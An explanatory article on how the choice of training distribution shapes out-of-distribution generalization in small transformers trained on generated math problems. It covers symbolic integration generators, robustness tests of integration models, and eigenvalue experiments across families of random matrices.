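# How Training Distributions Shape Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Mathematical Tasks

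## What is a training distribution, and what counts as going beyond it?

Out-of-distribution generalization is a trained model's ability to solve problems sampled differently from its training problems, while the rule that leads from problem to answer stays the same. Mathematics is well suited to studying this because a program generates the training problems, so an experimenter knows how often each kind appears and can change those frequencies and measure the effect. The models in these experiments are mostly small transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 for machine translation and now also used in language models.

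### Learning from generated problems

The method writes a problem and its solution each as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and trains a transformer to translate the first sequence into the second. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual for a software package for such experiments, gives the example of adding 12 and 23. The input is + 1 2 + 2 3, where each plus sign marks the start of a positive number, and the output is + 3 5.

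The model trains on one batch of problems at a time. It predicts a solution to each problem, and a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the correct solutions. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its output) in the direction that lowers the average loss over the batch. Every 300,000 examples, by default in Charton's package, the program measures the share of correct answers on problems held back from training.

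A model can be trained on any mathematical object that can be written as a sequence of tokens. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) put each operator before its arguments, so that 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2 and needs no parentheses. Integers have to be written in some base, and the choice can affect accuracy. The number 160 takes three digits in base 10 and two in base 30 (a 5 and a 10). In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) notes that the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5 in base 10, and by 2, 3 or 5 in base 30. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 models on the same arithmetic function and the same distribution of problems, each in a different base. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in base 24. Any comparison of training distributions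 therefore has to hold the base fixed.

A generator can supply new problems for as long as training lasts, but it cannot cover the space of possible problems. By Lample and Charton's formula, there are about 5 × 10³² expressions with 15 operators, counting only the four arithmetic operators and 11 possible symbols at the leaves of the expression tree, and excluding functions such as sine and logarithm. Their training sets held 20 to 40 million examples each. The design of the generator therefore determines which problems are common, even if it uses an obvious random procedure. Lample and Charton observe that naive ways of building random expressions favor deep nesting over breadth, or nesting on the left over nesting on the right, so they wrote an algorithm that gives every shape of expression the same probability.

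### Two averages

Call the training distribution P, so that P(x) is the probability that the generator produces problem x. Write f for the true rule and h for the function that the model computes. Training tries to lower this quantity:

training loss = Σ P(x) · ℓ(h(x), f(x))

The sum runs over all problems, and ℓ is the loss on one of them. The experimenter then scores the model under a test distribution Q:

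test accuracy = Σ Q(x) · [h(x) = f(x)]

The square bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When answers are real numbers, "correct" means within a stated tolerance, often a few percent. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) defines generalization this way, with two separate distributions, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) calls the same two averages source error and target error. Ordinary generalization is the case where Q equals P.

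The support of the training distribution P is the set of problems x with P(x) greater than zero. Problems outside the support add nothing to the training loss, whatever the model answers.

Suppose the true rule is f(x) = x and the generator draws only positive numbers. The absolute value |x| equals x on all positive numbers, so both functions have zero training loss. At −3, however, the true rule gives −3 and |x| gives 3. On a test set that is half negative, a model that learned x scores 100% and a model that learned |x| scores 50%. Infinitely many other functions also fit the training data perfectly. Any function of the form x + c(x) · (|x| − x) does, whatever c is, because |x| − x is zero on positive numbers. Abbe and colleagues describe the general case in the same way, as the true rule plus arbitrary multiples of expressions that are zero on every input seen in training.

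Drawing more positive numbers does not help. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls prediction outside the support ill-posed unless we assume something about how the training and test data are related. Similarly, Chen and Xia note that a standard term in error bounds, the average disagreement between the training rule and the test rule, can take any value once the training and test supports differ.

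A trained model still gives some answer at −3. The learner's bias, meaning its architecture and the way training searches for weights, determines that answer. There is a fairly complete theory for feedforward networks with the common ReLU activation, which are simpler than transformers. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that, outside the training range, these networks' predictions quickly become straight lines along any direction from the origin. An idealized, infinitely wide version provably recovers a linear rule from enough data if the training data cover all directions. In experiments where some coordinates took only one sign in training, the errors beyond the data were much larger, which is the same problem as with x and |x| but in more dimensions.

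The evidence for transformers is patchier. Abbe and colleagues found that, on inputs made of +1s and −1s, transformers tended to learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. In a small example from *Making Transformers Logical* (2026), the product x₀x₁ equals x₀ + x₁ − 1 on every input except (−1, −1). If training omits that input, the lower-degree formula fits all the training data, but at the omitted input it gives −3 where the product gives 1. Transformers don't always show this preference. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a transformer that learned the logical AND of 20 bits from data in which the last five bits never mattered. Contrary to the lowest-degree account, it then scored 100% on inputs where only those five mattered. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the preference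 can also fail when the inputs are plain integers, which is the more relevant case for arithmetic.

The random seed can also affect how a model generalizes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every training string satisfied both of two rules or neither: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and correct nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. The researchers then tested them on strings like ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule. Some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first symbol. Single-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their training settings and random seed. One training run is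 therefore weak evidence of how a training distribution affects generalization, because the same data with another seed may give the opposite result.

### Four kinds of shift

Test sets in this field depart from the training distribution in four main ways.

Test problems can be bigger than the training problems, either because their values fall outside the training range or because they are longer. For example, a model that has added numbers of up to six digits might be given ten-digit numbers. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) gives an algebraic example in which a model that has handled polynomials of degree 8 is given one of degree 9, so the new problem is an old one plus one more term. Solving problems longer than any in the training set is called length generalization.

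A difference in spectrum, the set of a matrix's eigenvalues, between training and test matrices is harder to see. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions, and two matrices of the same size with entries of similar magnitude can have very different ones. *Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) trained models to compute the eigenvalues of Wigner matrices, which are random symmetric matrices with independently drawn entries, and tested the models on matrices with only positive eigenvalues, as statistical covariance matrices have.

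Changing the generator can change the structure of the problems even when the task has the same name. For example, one program may make integration exercises by integrating random functions, while another differentiates random functions and uses the derivatives as the problems. Lample and Charton found that integrating tends to produce short problems with long solutions, while differentiating tends to produce long problems with short solutions.

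A problem can also go beyond the training distribution by combining known parts in a new way. In *OMEGA*, a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a model on the greatest common divisor of integers and, separately, on the roots of polynomials, then ask for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. No part of such a problem has to be larger than in training. Longer problems, however, usually contain combinations that shorter ones lack, so separating the effect of new combinations from that of length takes some care. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and tests new combinations only at puzzle sizes the model has already seen.

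### Rare problems and impossible ones

These categories do not settle whether a test problem lies outside the support. A ten-digit number does if the generator stops at one million. But a Wigner matrix can by chance have only positive eigenvalues, so when the training data are Wigner matrices, some matrices with only positive eigenvalues are inside the support, though rare. The training loss contains a term for any problem inside the support, however small its weight, so more data or a different weighting can help. More data from the same P adds nothing for problems outside the support.

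A shift inside the support can still be severe. *Int2Int* demonstrates a transformer that predicts the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number that describes how plentiful the curve's rational points are, from the coefficients of its equation. The model answers correctly for 49.9% of test curves drawn like the training data, but its accuracy is 88.7% on rank 1, 14.6% on rank 0 and 4.1% on rank 2. Rank 1 makes up almost half of the data. On a test set with equal numbers of the three ranks, the same model would average about 36%, barely better than always answering 1. Researchers call a test set stratified when it has equally many examples of each class of answer or difficulty. Every type of curve in this one also appears in training, but the rare types count for more of the score.

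Two distributions with the same support can differ greatly, as the sampling of integers shows. If whole numbers are drawn uniformly from one to one million, 90% of them have six digits, 9% have five, and only nine in a million have one. Log-uniform sampling instead makes each order of magnitude equally likely. Charton used it for the greatest common divisor, drawing a real number uniformly between 0 and the logarithm of one million, exponentiating it and rounding to the nearest integer. About one sixth of the resulting numbers have each length from one to six digits. The table gives the expected counts in a training run of 300 million pairs, the length of his log-uniform runs.

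| Pairs of operands | Uniform sampling | Log-uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Both have six digits | 243 million | about 8 million |
| Both below 100 | about 3 | about 33 million |
| Both below 10 | 0.02 | about 8 million |
| Exactly (6, 9) | 0.0003 | about 29,000 |

The pair (6, 9) has a positive probability under both uniform and log-uniform sampling, so it is formally in the support of both. But a finite training set of uniform pairs will almost certainly not include it, and a sufficiently rare problem is effectively absent from training even if it is in the support. Log-uniform sampling produces more small numbers and fewer large ones, so pairs of six-digit numbers fall from 81% of the data to under 3%. Charton used it to improve performance on test sets he had left unchanged, where most operands still had six digits.

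### Why mathematics, and what small models leave open

Few subjects outside mathematics allow this much control. Nobody can write down the distribution behind a large collection of web text. Sun and colleagues note that collections of competition problems mix topics and difficulty levels, which makes it hard to isolate why a model succeeds or fails. Their benchmark uses 40 problem templates, each with a numerical measure of complexity. Models train on problems below a complexity threshold and are tested on problems above it, and a program computes every answer.

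The size of the problem space also makes memorization an unlikely explanation for success. Charton and Narayanan drew their inputs from 500 billion odd numbers and trained on about 300 million examples, less than 0.1% of the total, so training and test sets hardly overlapped. Exact answers also make it possible to learn from a model's mistakes. Charton and Narayanan's task came from the Collatz problem, which repeatedly replaces a number n with n/2 if it is even and (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. The model had to predict the result of a whole run of these steps. By comparing wrong answers with correct ones, they showed that in over 90% of failures the model had done the right calculation with the wrong number of repetitions, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

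The same simplicity limits what these experiments can establish. A typical model has four to six layers and learns a single task from random initial weights, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from text that covers many other subjects, in proportions that nobody chose for teaching arithmetic. A small model's failure on a shifted test set is evidence about its training data, but it is little evidence about whether a large language model can do the same calculation.

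Few studies directly check whether findings from small models trained only on mathematics problems carry over to larger language models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did so with a model of about one billion parameters, replacing 0.09% of its training data with 500,000 generated school mathematics problems from an earlier study of such small models. The larger model approached the problems in much the same way as the small models but solved fewer of them.

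## Why does a model that integrates one kind of function fail on another?

Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation follows a few mechanical rules, so a short program can differentiate any formula. Integration has no such simple procedure, and many functions, such as exp(x²), have no elementary integral, meaning no formula built from arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses. Training a model on integrals therefore requires a way to get millions of correct answers to hard problems. Lample and Charton used three methods. A model trained on data from one method solved nearly every new problem generated by that method, but could fail on most problems generated by another.

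### Three generators

The forward generator draws a random function and tries to integrate it with SymPy, a computer algebra system (a program that manipulates formulas exactly). If SymPy succeeds, the function and its integral become a training pair. Otherwise the generator discards the function. For example, the integral of arccos(x) is x·arccos(x) − √(1 − x²), so a problem of 2 symbols has an answer of 11, counting in prefix notation without the signs of integers.

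Forward problems are short partly because of this filter. Long random functions rarely have an elementary integral, and SymPy fails to integrate many of those that do, so most of the functions that remain are short. Their answers are long because integrating a product often takes several steps, each of which adds a term. For example, the integral of x³·log(x²)⁴ is a sum of five terms.

The backward generator draws the answer first. It picks a random function, differentiates it, and uses the derivative as the problem. If it draws x·tan(eˣ/x), the problem is to integrate

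tan(eˣ/x) + (x − 1)·eˣ / (x·cos²(eˣ/x))

Here the answer has 7 symbols and the problem has 22. Differentiation copies the inner expression eˣ/x into both terms, and deeper nesting causes more copying. *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, Davis's (2019) review of Lample and Charton's work, gives the example of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))). Its derivative is a product of four cosines, each repeating the full argument of the sine it came from, so the length of such a derivative grows with the square of the function's length.

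Backward generation suits any problem whose answer is easier to make up than to find. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, describe its use for Gröbner bases, a convenient standard form for systems of polynomial equations. Other researchers have used it for Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a dynamical system is stable.

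It also misses many easy problems. To produce x³·sin(x), the backward generator would have to draw exactly −x³·cos(x) + 3x²·sin(x) + 6x·cos(x) − 6·sin(x), with 15 operators and every coefficient right. Lample and Charton's third generator fills this gap with the rule for integration by parts. For two random functions F and G with derivatives f and g,

∫ F·g = F·G − ∫ f·G

If the dataset already contains the integral of f·G, this formula gives the integral of F·g. For example, if F = x and G = sin(x), then f·G is sin(x), whose integral is −cos(x), so the integral of x·cos(x) is x·sin(x) + cos(x). The generator can then use that result to find the integral of x²·sin(x), and by repeating this step it can reach functions like x¹⁰·sin(x) without an external integration program.

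The three training sets look very different. Lengths are in tokens.

| Generator | Training pairs | Average problem | Average answer | Longest problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 | 49.6 | 69 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 | 450 |
| Integration by parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 | 226 |

### The cross-test

Lample and Charton trained the same six-layer transformer on four combinations of these sets and tested each model on new problems from all three generators. The scores below use beam search with a beam size of 50, which keeps the 50 most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. A problem counts as solved if any of the 50 finished answers has the right derivative.

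| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | Integration-by-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward + parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The backward-trained model failed on functions as simple as x⁵·sin(x). Lample and Charton argue that this apparent generalization problem is "a consequence of data generation". In backward data, integrating almost always makes an expression shorter, so the model learns to give short answers, which are usually wrong on forward problems. The forward-trained model tends to give long answers instead. Its 88.9% accuracy on integration-by-parts problems fits this account, because those problems are about as short as the ones it trained on.

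The forward and backward sets differ in more than answer length. The average backward problem, at 70 tokens, is longer than the longest problem in the forward training set, so the forward-trained model also had to handle inputs longer than any it had seen in training. In addition, the forward set contains only functions that SymPy can integrate, and SymPy solves just 30% of the backward test set. The forward-trained model did integrate some functions that SymPy could not, such as x²·(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x·tan(x) + 1, the derivative of x²·tan(x) + x. The cross-test does not separate the effects of answer length, problem length and SymPy's limitations on the 17.2% result.

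This is still a failure of generalization, even if the training data explains it. The rule for integrating is the same in all three sets, so the score of a model that had learned it would not depend on which program generated the problem. The experiment does show that changing the training distribution helps. Adding forward data raised the forward score to 94.3%, as expected, since the forward test then resembles part of the training data. The rise from 27.5% to 56.1% is more informative because that model was trained on no forward data. Its training data did include 20 million short problems with somewhat longer answers, which moved its training distribution toward the test.

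### What the comparison with Mathematica measured

Lample and Charton's best-known result was that their model beat commercial software. It solved 98.4% of 500 backward problems with a single answer each and 99.6% with ten candidates each. Mathematica solved 84.0% within 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. They excluded forward problems from the comparison because a computer algebra system had already solved all of them.

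Davis called the result impressive but the claim "very much overstated". All 500 problems were long expressions with much shorter elementary integrals. He considered this a niche that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to care about. He argued that the experiment supported a claim only about enormously complex functions of a single variable x whose integrals are much smaller and contain no constants except integers from −5 to 5.

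Some evidence suggests that people's actual requests look different. In *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) examined 8,174 integrals from the test suite of Maplesoft, the company behind Maple. The suite grew partly out of users' bug reports and feature requests. The average problem had 2.6 operands and the average answer had 6.5. Operand count is a crude measure of length, but these averages suggest that the problems are closer to forward data than to backward data. Software scores also vary a lot with the test set. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) combined eight neural models to reach 99.79%, and Mathematica came second on the same problems with 98.30%.

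Davis's other objections concern problems that the generators practically never produce. One is the integral of sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)), which is x because the integrand equals 1. Davis argued that the backward and integration-by-parts generators cannot produce this problem and that the forward generator is extremely unlikely to. Lample and Charton's clean-up step also rewrites cos²(x) + sin²(x) as 1, so even if the forward generator produced the problem, it would probably become trivial before reaching the training set. Davis was also certain that the model could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), because no training problem contained a second letter.

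He also suggested, though nobody had tested it, that the model could fail if someone shuffled the factors of a derivative. A differentiation program writes those factors in a fixed order, and the model may have come to rely on that order.

Most complicated random functions have no elementary integral. The model always gives an answer, so it would be wrong on nearly all of a test set of such functions, while Mathematica would return no answer or time out. Differentiating the model's answer and comparing the result with the original function would catch these errors, but the comparison requires a good program for deciding whether two long formulas are equal.

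According to Davis, Charton replied that the system did not simplify problems before integrating them and so could not have solved the ones that depend on simplification. Davis did not consider this a serious flaw in the method. He suggested running a simplifier first and using an "uglifier" to add disguised easy problems to the training set.

### Small changes to easy problems

Davis's review contained no experiments, but Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) ran some in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, using Lample and Charton's published model trained on all three generators. With ten candidate answers per problem, the model solved 95.6% to 99.6% of each of the three test sets.

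The researchers first tested the model on textbook functions with random whole-number coefficients up to 100, using 1,000 pairs of coefficients for each function. The table shows how often the model failed when they checked only its top answer, its top 10 or its top 50.

| Problem | Top answer | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁·x | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁·ln(k₂·x) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁·x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
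| k₁·exp(k₂·x) | 30.3% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| k₁·sin(k₂·x) | 29.7% | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| k₁·cos(k₂·x) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| k₁·tan(k₂·x) | 24.2% | 17.4% | 13.9% |

The logarithm is easy because its integral, k₁·x·(ln(k₂·x) − 1), only requires copying the two coefficients into place. The functions with high failure rates require dividing one number by another. The model integrated 30·cos(39x) correctly, but for 17·cos(83x) it gave sin(83x)/17 instead of 17·sin(83x)/83. It also integrated 26x⁴² correctly but failed on 88x⁴².

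These coefficients are within the training range. In a sample of 200,000 training expressions, 99.4% of the positive integers were below 100. But the generators put only integers from −5 to 5 into their random expressions, and larger ones appear when differentiation or simplification combines them. A specific pair such as 17 and 83 inside a bare cosine must therefore be very rare. Such problems may be in the support of the training distribution but effectively absent from training, like pairs of small numbers under uniform sampling.

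Welleck and colleagues also made slight changes to validation problems that the model had solved. The model's top answer was wrong 16.3% of the time when they multiplied the function by a whole number up to 100, and 3.3% of the time when they added eˣ.

The model had more trouble with sums. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a model that can integrate two functions has what it needs to integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues randomly added together functions that the model could integrate individually. The figures are failure rates for the model's top answer.

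| Functions added | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook functions with coefficients | 29.2% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Powers and roots of x | 84.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Validation problems | 15.0% | 43.6% | 79.2% |

For instance, the model integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, but for their sum it gave x²⁰⁵/205. Length does not explain the last row, because the researchers used only validation problems short enough to keep the sums within the lengths seen in training. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), a study of language models, also presents a sum of functions as one integral, but requires a separate answer for each term so that a program can check each one.

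The model failed more often as functions moved further outside the training range. The training functions had at most 15 operators. On new functions of that size from the same generating process, the model's top answer was wrong 1.6% of the time. The failure rate rose to 10.7% at 20 operators, 37.1% at 30 and 59.2% at 35. Very large coefficients brought the failure rate close to 100% for some of the textbook functions.

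### Searching for failures

Handpicked tests find only the weaknesses that someone thought of, so Welleck and colleagues also automated the search with a genetic algorithm called SAGGA. It starts from a few seed problems, such as 1, x and x² + x + 1, and makes random changes to their expression trees, such as replacing a number or adding a term. It runs the model on each new problem and gives high scores to those the model gets wrong, with a bonus for shorter ones. SAGGA archives the best problems, then groups the candidates into clusters of similar problems and uses the highest scorers from each cluster as the next seeds. The clustering keeps it from collecting many variants of one failure.

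With its general settings, SAGGA collected 1,000 failures in three rounds of about four minutes each. Some were on very simple problems. The model integrated the constant −103 correctly, but for −104 it gave x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625 instead of −104x. Such a roundabout answer suggests that the model had not learned the rule for constants. Other failures are less damning, such as the one on 169·sin(4x)/x, whose integral requires a special function that the training data never included. That failure reflects a limit of the training distribution rather than a misapplied rule.

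The model's errors come mainly from the probabilities it assigns to answers, rather than from beam search missing a likely correct one. Welleck and colleagues widened the beam to 500 on problems like k₁·exp(k₂·x). When none of the 500 candidates was right, the model had given its top, wrong answer a probability of 0.94 on average, and the 500 together covered more than 99% of the total probability. A better search could only have found answers to which the model assigned very low probability. On ordinary forward problems that the model got wrong, it scored the reference answer below its top answer 91.6% of the time.

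Such a model can score 99% on a test because any narrow family of functions makes up too little of the generator's output to affect the score much. A model with 99.7% accuracy could fail on every member of a family that accounts for 0.3% of the data. Integers between 100 and 200 were similarly rare, at only 0.2% of the positive integers in the training sample. The high scores accurately reflect performance on the generator's typical outputs, but a user may want to integrate an atypical function, such as a bare cosine.

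The test sets were also less independent of the training data than they seemed. Barket and colleagues cite a check by Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues, who replaced every coefficient with the same placeholder and compared the two sets. Only 35% of the forward data, 75% of the backward data and 24% of the integration-by-parts data remained unique, so many test problems were training problems with different numbers. The test therefore contained fewer new kinds of problem than its size suggests, though the overlap did not guarantee right answers, since changed coefficients often led to errors in Welleck's experiments.

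### Less biased generators

Several later projects tried to fix the training data. Barket and colleagues built a generator from the Risch algorithm, a procedure for deciding whether a function has an elementary integral and finding it if so. The generator picks a denominator, then finds the numerators that give the fraction an elementary integral. If the denominator is log(x) + 1, the numerator must be a constant divided by x. The generator can therefore produce 1/(x·(log(x) + 1)), whose integral is log(log(x) + 1), but not 1/(log(x) + 1), which has no elementary integral.

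They compared 10,000 pairs from each generator. The problem and the answer differed by fewer than 10 tokens in 9% of backward pairs, 29% of forward pairs, 65% of integration-by-parts pairs and 86% of the new ones. After they replaced coefficients with a placeholder, 97% of the new problems were still unique. But the new generator covered a narrower range of functions. It left out roots, for example, and could not handle most nested combinations of logarithms and exponentials.

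Barket, England and Gerhard (2024) present the same team's second, simpler generator in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*. It addresses a gap in backward data. Differentiating 1/log(x) + 1/log²(x) gives fractions with log²(x) and log³(x) in the denominator, but none with log(x) to the first power. A 1/(x·log(x)) term appears only if the function being differentiated also contains log(log(x)), and a random draw is unlikely to include the right extra logarithm. A theorem of Liouville says that every elementary integral consists of one ordinary part plus constant multiples of logarithms. The generator draws an ordinary part, adds logarithms of the factors in its denominator, and differentiates the result.

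In a sample of 100,000 problems, no two were the same when coefficients were ignored. Problems still tended to be longer than their answers, though much less so than in backward data. The team noted that no generator yet covered the region between forward data and theirs, and that disguised easy problems like Davis's were still unlikely to be generated.

Both papers measured properties of the data, but neither trained an integrator on it, so there is no cross-test to show whether better-balanced lengths improve generalization. The nearest evidence comes from the task of choosing among Maple's 12 integration methods. Shafiq and colleagues describe how the same team trained networks to do this using data from the old and new generators together. An independent dataset still exposed generalization problems. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) continues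 in this direction with a network that ranks the methods but does not integrate.

### Choosing steps instead of writing answers

Another approach is to change what the model produces. In *AlphaIntegrator*, Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024) trained a 10-million-parameter transformer to choose the next step of an integration, such as a particular substitution, which a symbolic engine then carries out. The engine permits only valid steps, so a bad choice may waste time but can't produce a wrong answer. The training data came from about 5 million random functions generated with Lample and Charton's algorithm. SymPy's step-by-step integrator solved those it could, and integration by parts supplied more examples, for a total of 42.5 million steps.

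The system solved 87.3% of 10,000 held-out problems, while SymPy's step-by-step integrator solved 83.3%, even though the solutions came from SymPy and it had 120 seconds per problem compared with the system's 10. The system also explored about half as many intermediate expressions per solved problem.

Ünsal and colleagues then repeated Welleck's coefficient tests. With a beam of 5, their system failed on none of the cosine problems, 0.2% of the sine problems and 6.2% of the exponential ones. The older model, with a beam of 10, failed on 20.7%, 19.6% and 20.8%. The comparison is not quite even, because the new tests used coefficients up to 50, while the older model's figures match those that Welleck and colleagues obtained with coefficients up to 100. But that difference alone probably doesn't explain a drop from 20.7% to zero. A plausible reason is that the engine does the division, so the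 model only has to recognize a cosine and choose a rule, whatever the numbers are. Tangents remained difficult, with a failure rate of 14.1%.

This reduces the problem of unfamiliar coefficients more than any of the new generators has been shown to. But it works by taking the arithmetic away from the model, so it doesn't show which training distribution would have taught a model to divide.

The scores from 2019 to 2021 come from small models that write an integral in one go, so they don't show what current AI systems can integrate. *Func-JEPA* (2026), which trains a model to integrate functions represented as vectors, also retested Lample and Charton's 2019 model and reproduced the same weakness. The 2019 model solved 90.0% of 30 hard integrals that require substitution or integration by parts, but only 68.7% of 300 other integrals, whose coefficients were often larger than the small integers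 in its training expressions. SymPy solved 100% of the first set and 99.3% of the second.

Comparisons like this one still depend on which problems each team chooses. Shafiq and colleagues found no agreed benchmark for symbolic integration. However, there is already a collection of more than 72,000 problems, compiled for the rule-based integrator RUBI, that is independent of Lample and Charton's generators.

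## Which random matrices teach a model to find eigenvalues in general?

The data sets in Lample and Charton's integration experiment differed in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell which difference caused a failure. Symmetric matrices allow a cleaner test because all 5×5 matrices make problems of the same length, and an experimenter can change the eigenvalues without changing anything else about the generator. Charton began these experiments in 2021 and extended them a year later. Models trained on the most obvious kind of random matrix did well on that kind but badly on every other.

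### Eigenvalues and the semicircle law

An eigenvalue of a matrix M is a number λ such that Mv = λv for some nonzero vector v, called an eigenvector. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A symmetric n×n matrix has n real eigenvalues, counting repeats, and n eigenvectors at right angles to each other.

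The simplest way to make a random symmetric matrix is to draw the entries on and above the diagonal independently from one distribution with mean zero, then copy the upper half into the lower half. The result is a Wigner matrix. If the entries have standard deviation s, and σ = s√n, then for large n the eigenvalues have the density

p(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²) for λ between −2σ and 2σ

and zero elsewhere. This is the semicircle law, named after the shape of the curve. It describes the average density for large matrices, as *How many eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix are positive?* (2010) notes, and small matrices follow it only roughly. Charton's main experiments use 5×5 matrices whose entries are Gaussian with standard deviation 10/√3, or about 5.8. That makes σ about 12.9, so most eigenvalues lie between −26 and 26.

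### Building a matrix with chosen eigenvalues

To get a different spectrum, Charton starts from a Wigner matrix M and factors it as

M = PDPᵀ

Here D has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the columns of P are eigenvectors of length 1, and Pᵀ is P with rows and columns swapped. He replaces D with a new diagonal matrix D′, whose n diagonal entries he draws from another distribution. The product PD′Pᵀ is a symmetric matrix with the new eigenvalues and the old eigenvectors.

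In the example above, replacing the eigenvalues 3 and 1 with 3 and −1 gives the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The entries are the same four numbers in different places, so one cannot tell from their sizes alone which matrix has only positive eigenvalues.

Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, used seven families of matrices:

| Family | Where the eigenvalues come from | Signs |
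|---|---|---|
| Wigner | A Wigner matrix with Gaussian entries, unchanged | Both |
| Uniform | Independent draws from a uniform distribution | Both |
| Gaussian | Independent draws from a Gaussian distribution | Both |
| Laplace | Independent draws from a Laplace distribution | Both |
| Absolute Wigner | Absolute values of a Wigner matrix's eigenvalues | Positive |
| Absolute Laplace | Absolute values of Laplace draws | Positive |
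| Marchenko–Pastur | The product NᵀN, where N has independent Gaussian entries | Positive |

Matrices in the Wigner family have Gaussian entries, while those in the Gaussian family have Gaussian eigenvalues. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, so it produces more values very close to zero and very far from it than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Marchenko–Pastur matrices resemble covariance matrices computed from data.

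### The seven-by-seven test

In the 2021 paper, models trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues also worked on Wigner matrices and on matrices with positive eigenvalues, but models trained on Wigner matrices did not work on the other kinds. In 2022 Charton trained one transformer on each of the seven families and tested each model on all seven. The models have six encoder layers, which read the matrix, and one decoder layer, which writes the eigenvalues. The table gives the percentage of 5×5 test matrices that each model solved.

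| Training family | Wigner | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace | Absolute Wigner | Absolute Laplace | Marchenko–Pastur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Uniform | 93 | 100 | 76 | 70 | 92 | 70 | 2 |
| Wigner | 100 | 34 | 36 | 39 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 76 | 100 |
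| Absolute Laplace | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Absolute Wigner | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 78 | 20 |

Every model scored 100% on the matrix family it was trained on, so an ordinary test set would not have distinguished them. Charton calls the Wigner family the worst choice for generalization. Training on absolute Wigner matrices is about as bad, though few people would choose that family as a default. Models trained on either family average 19% on the other six.

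The models trained on positive eigenvalues scored at most 5% on the families with both signs. Charton explains that their training data contained no negative eigenvalues. He notes that 4% to 5% is roughly the share of matrices in those test sets that have only positive eigenvalues. With five independent signs, that share is 1/32, or 3.1%. The small excess may come from matrices whose only negative eigenvalues are close to zero, where a wrong sign causes little error.

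Models could learn the test family faster by training on a different one. The next table shows how many million training examples each model needed to reach 99% accuracy on two of the test sets. A dash means Charton reports no such result.

| Training family | Wigner test | Absolute Wigner test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Wigner | 3.6 | – |
| Absolute Wigner | – | 4.5 |
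| Absolute Laplace | – | 3.9 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | – | 7.5 |

The Gaussian-trained model learned the eigenvalues of positive matrices from fewer than half as many examples as the model trained only on positive matrices. Charton gives one number per model and doesn't report how much results vary between random seeds, so the gap between 2.4 and 2.7 million examples may be due to chance. The gap between 2.1 and 4.5 million is harder to attribute to chance.

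### Larger matrices

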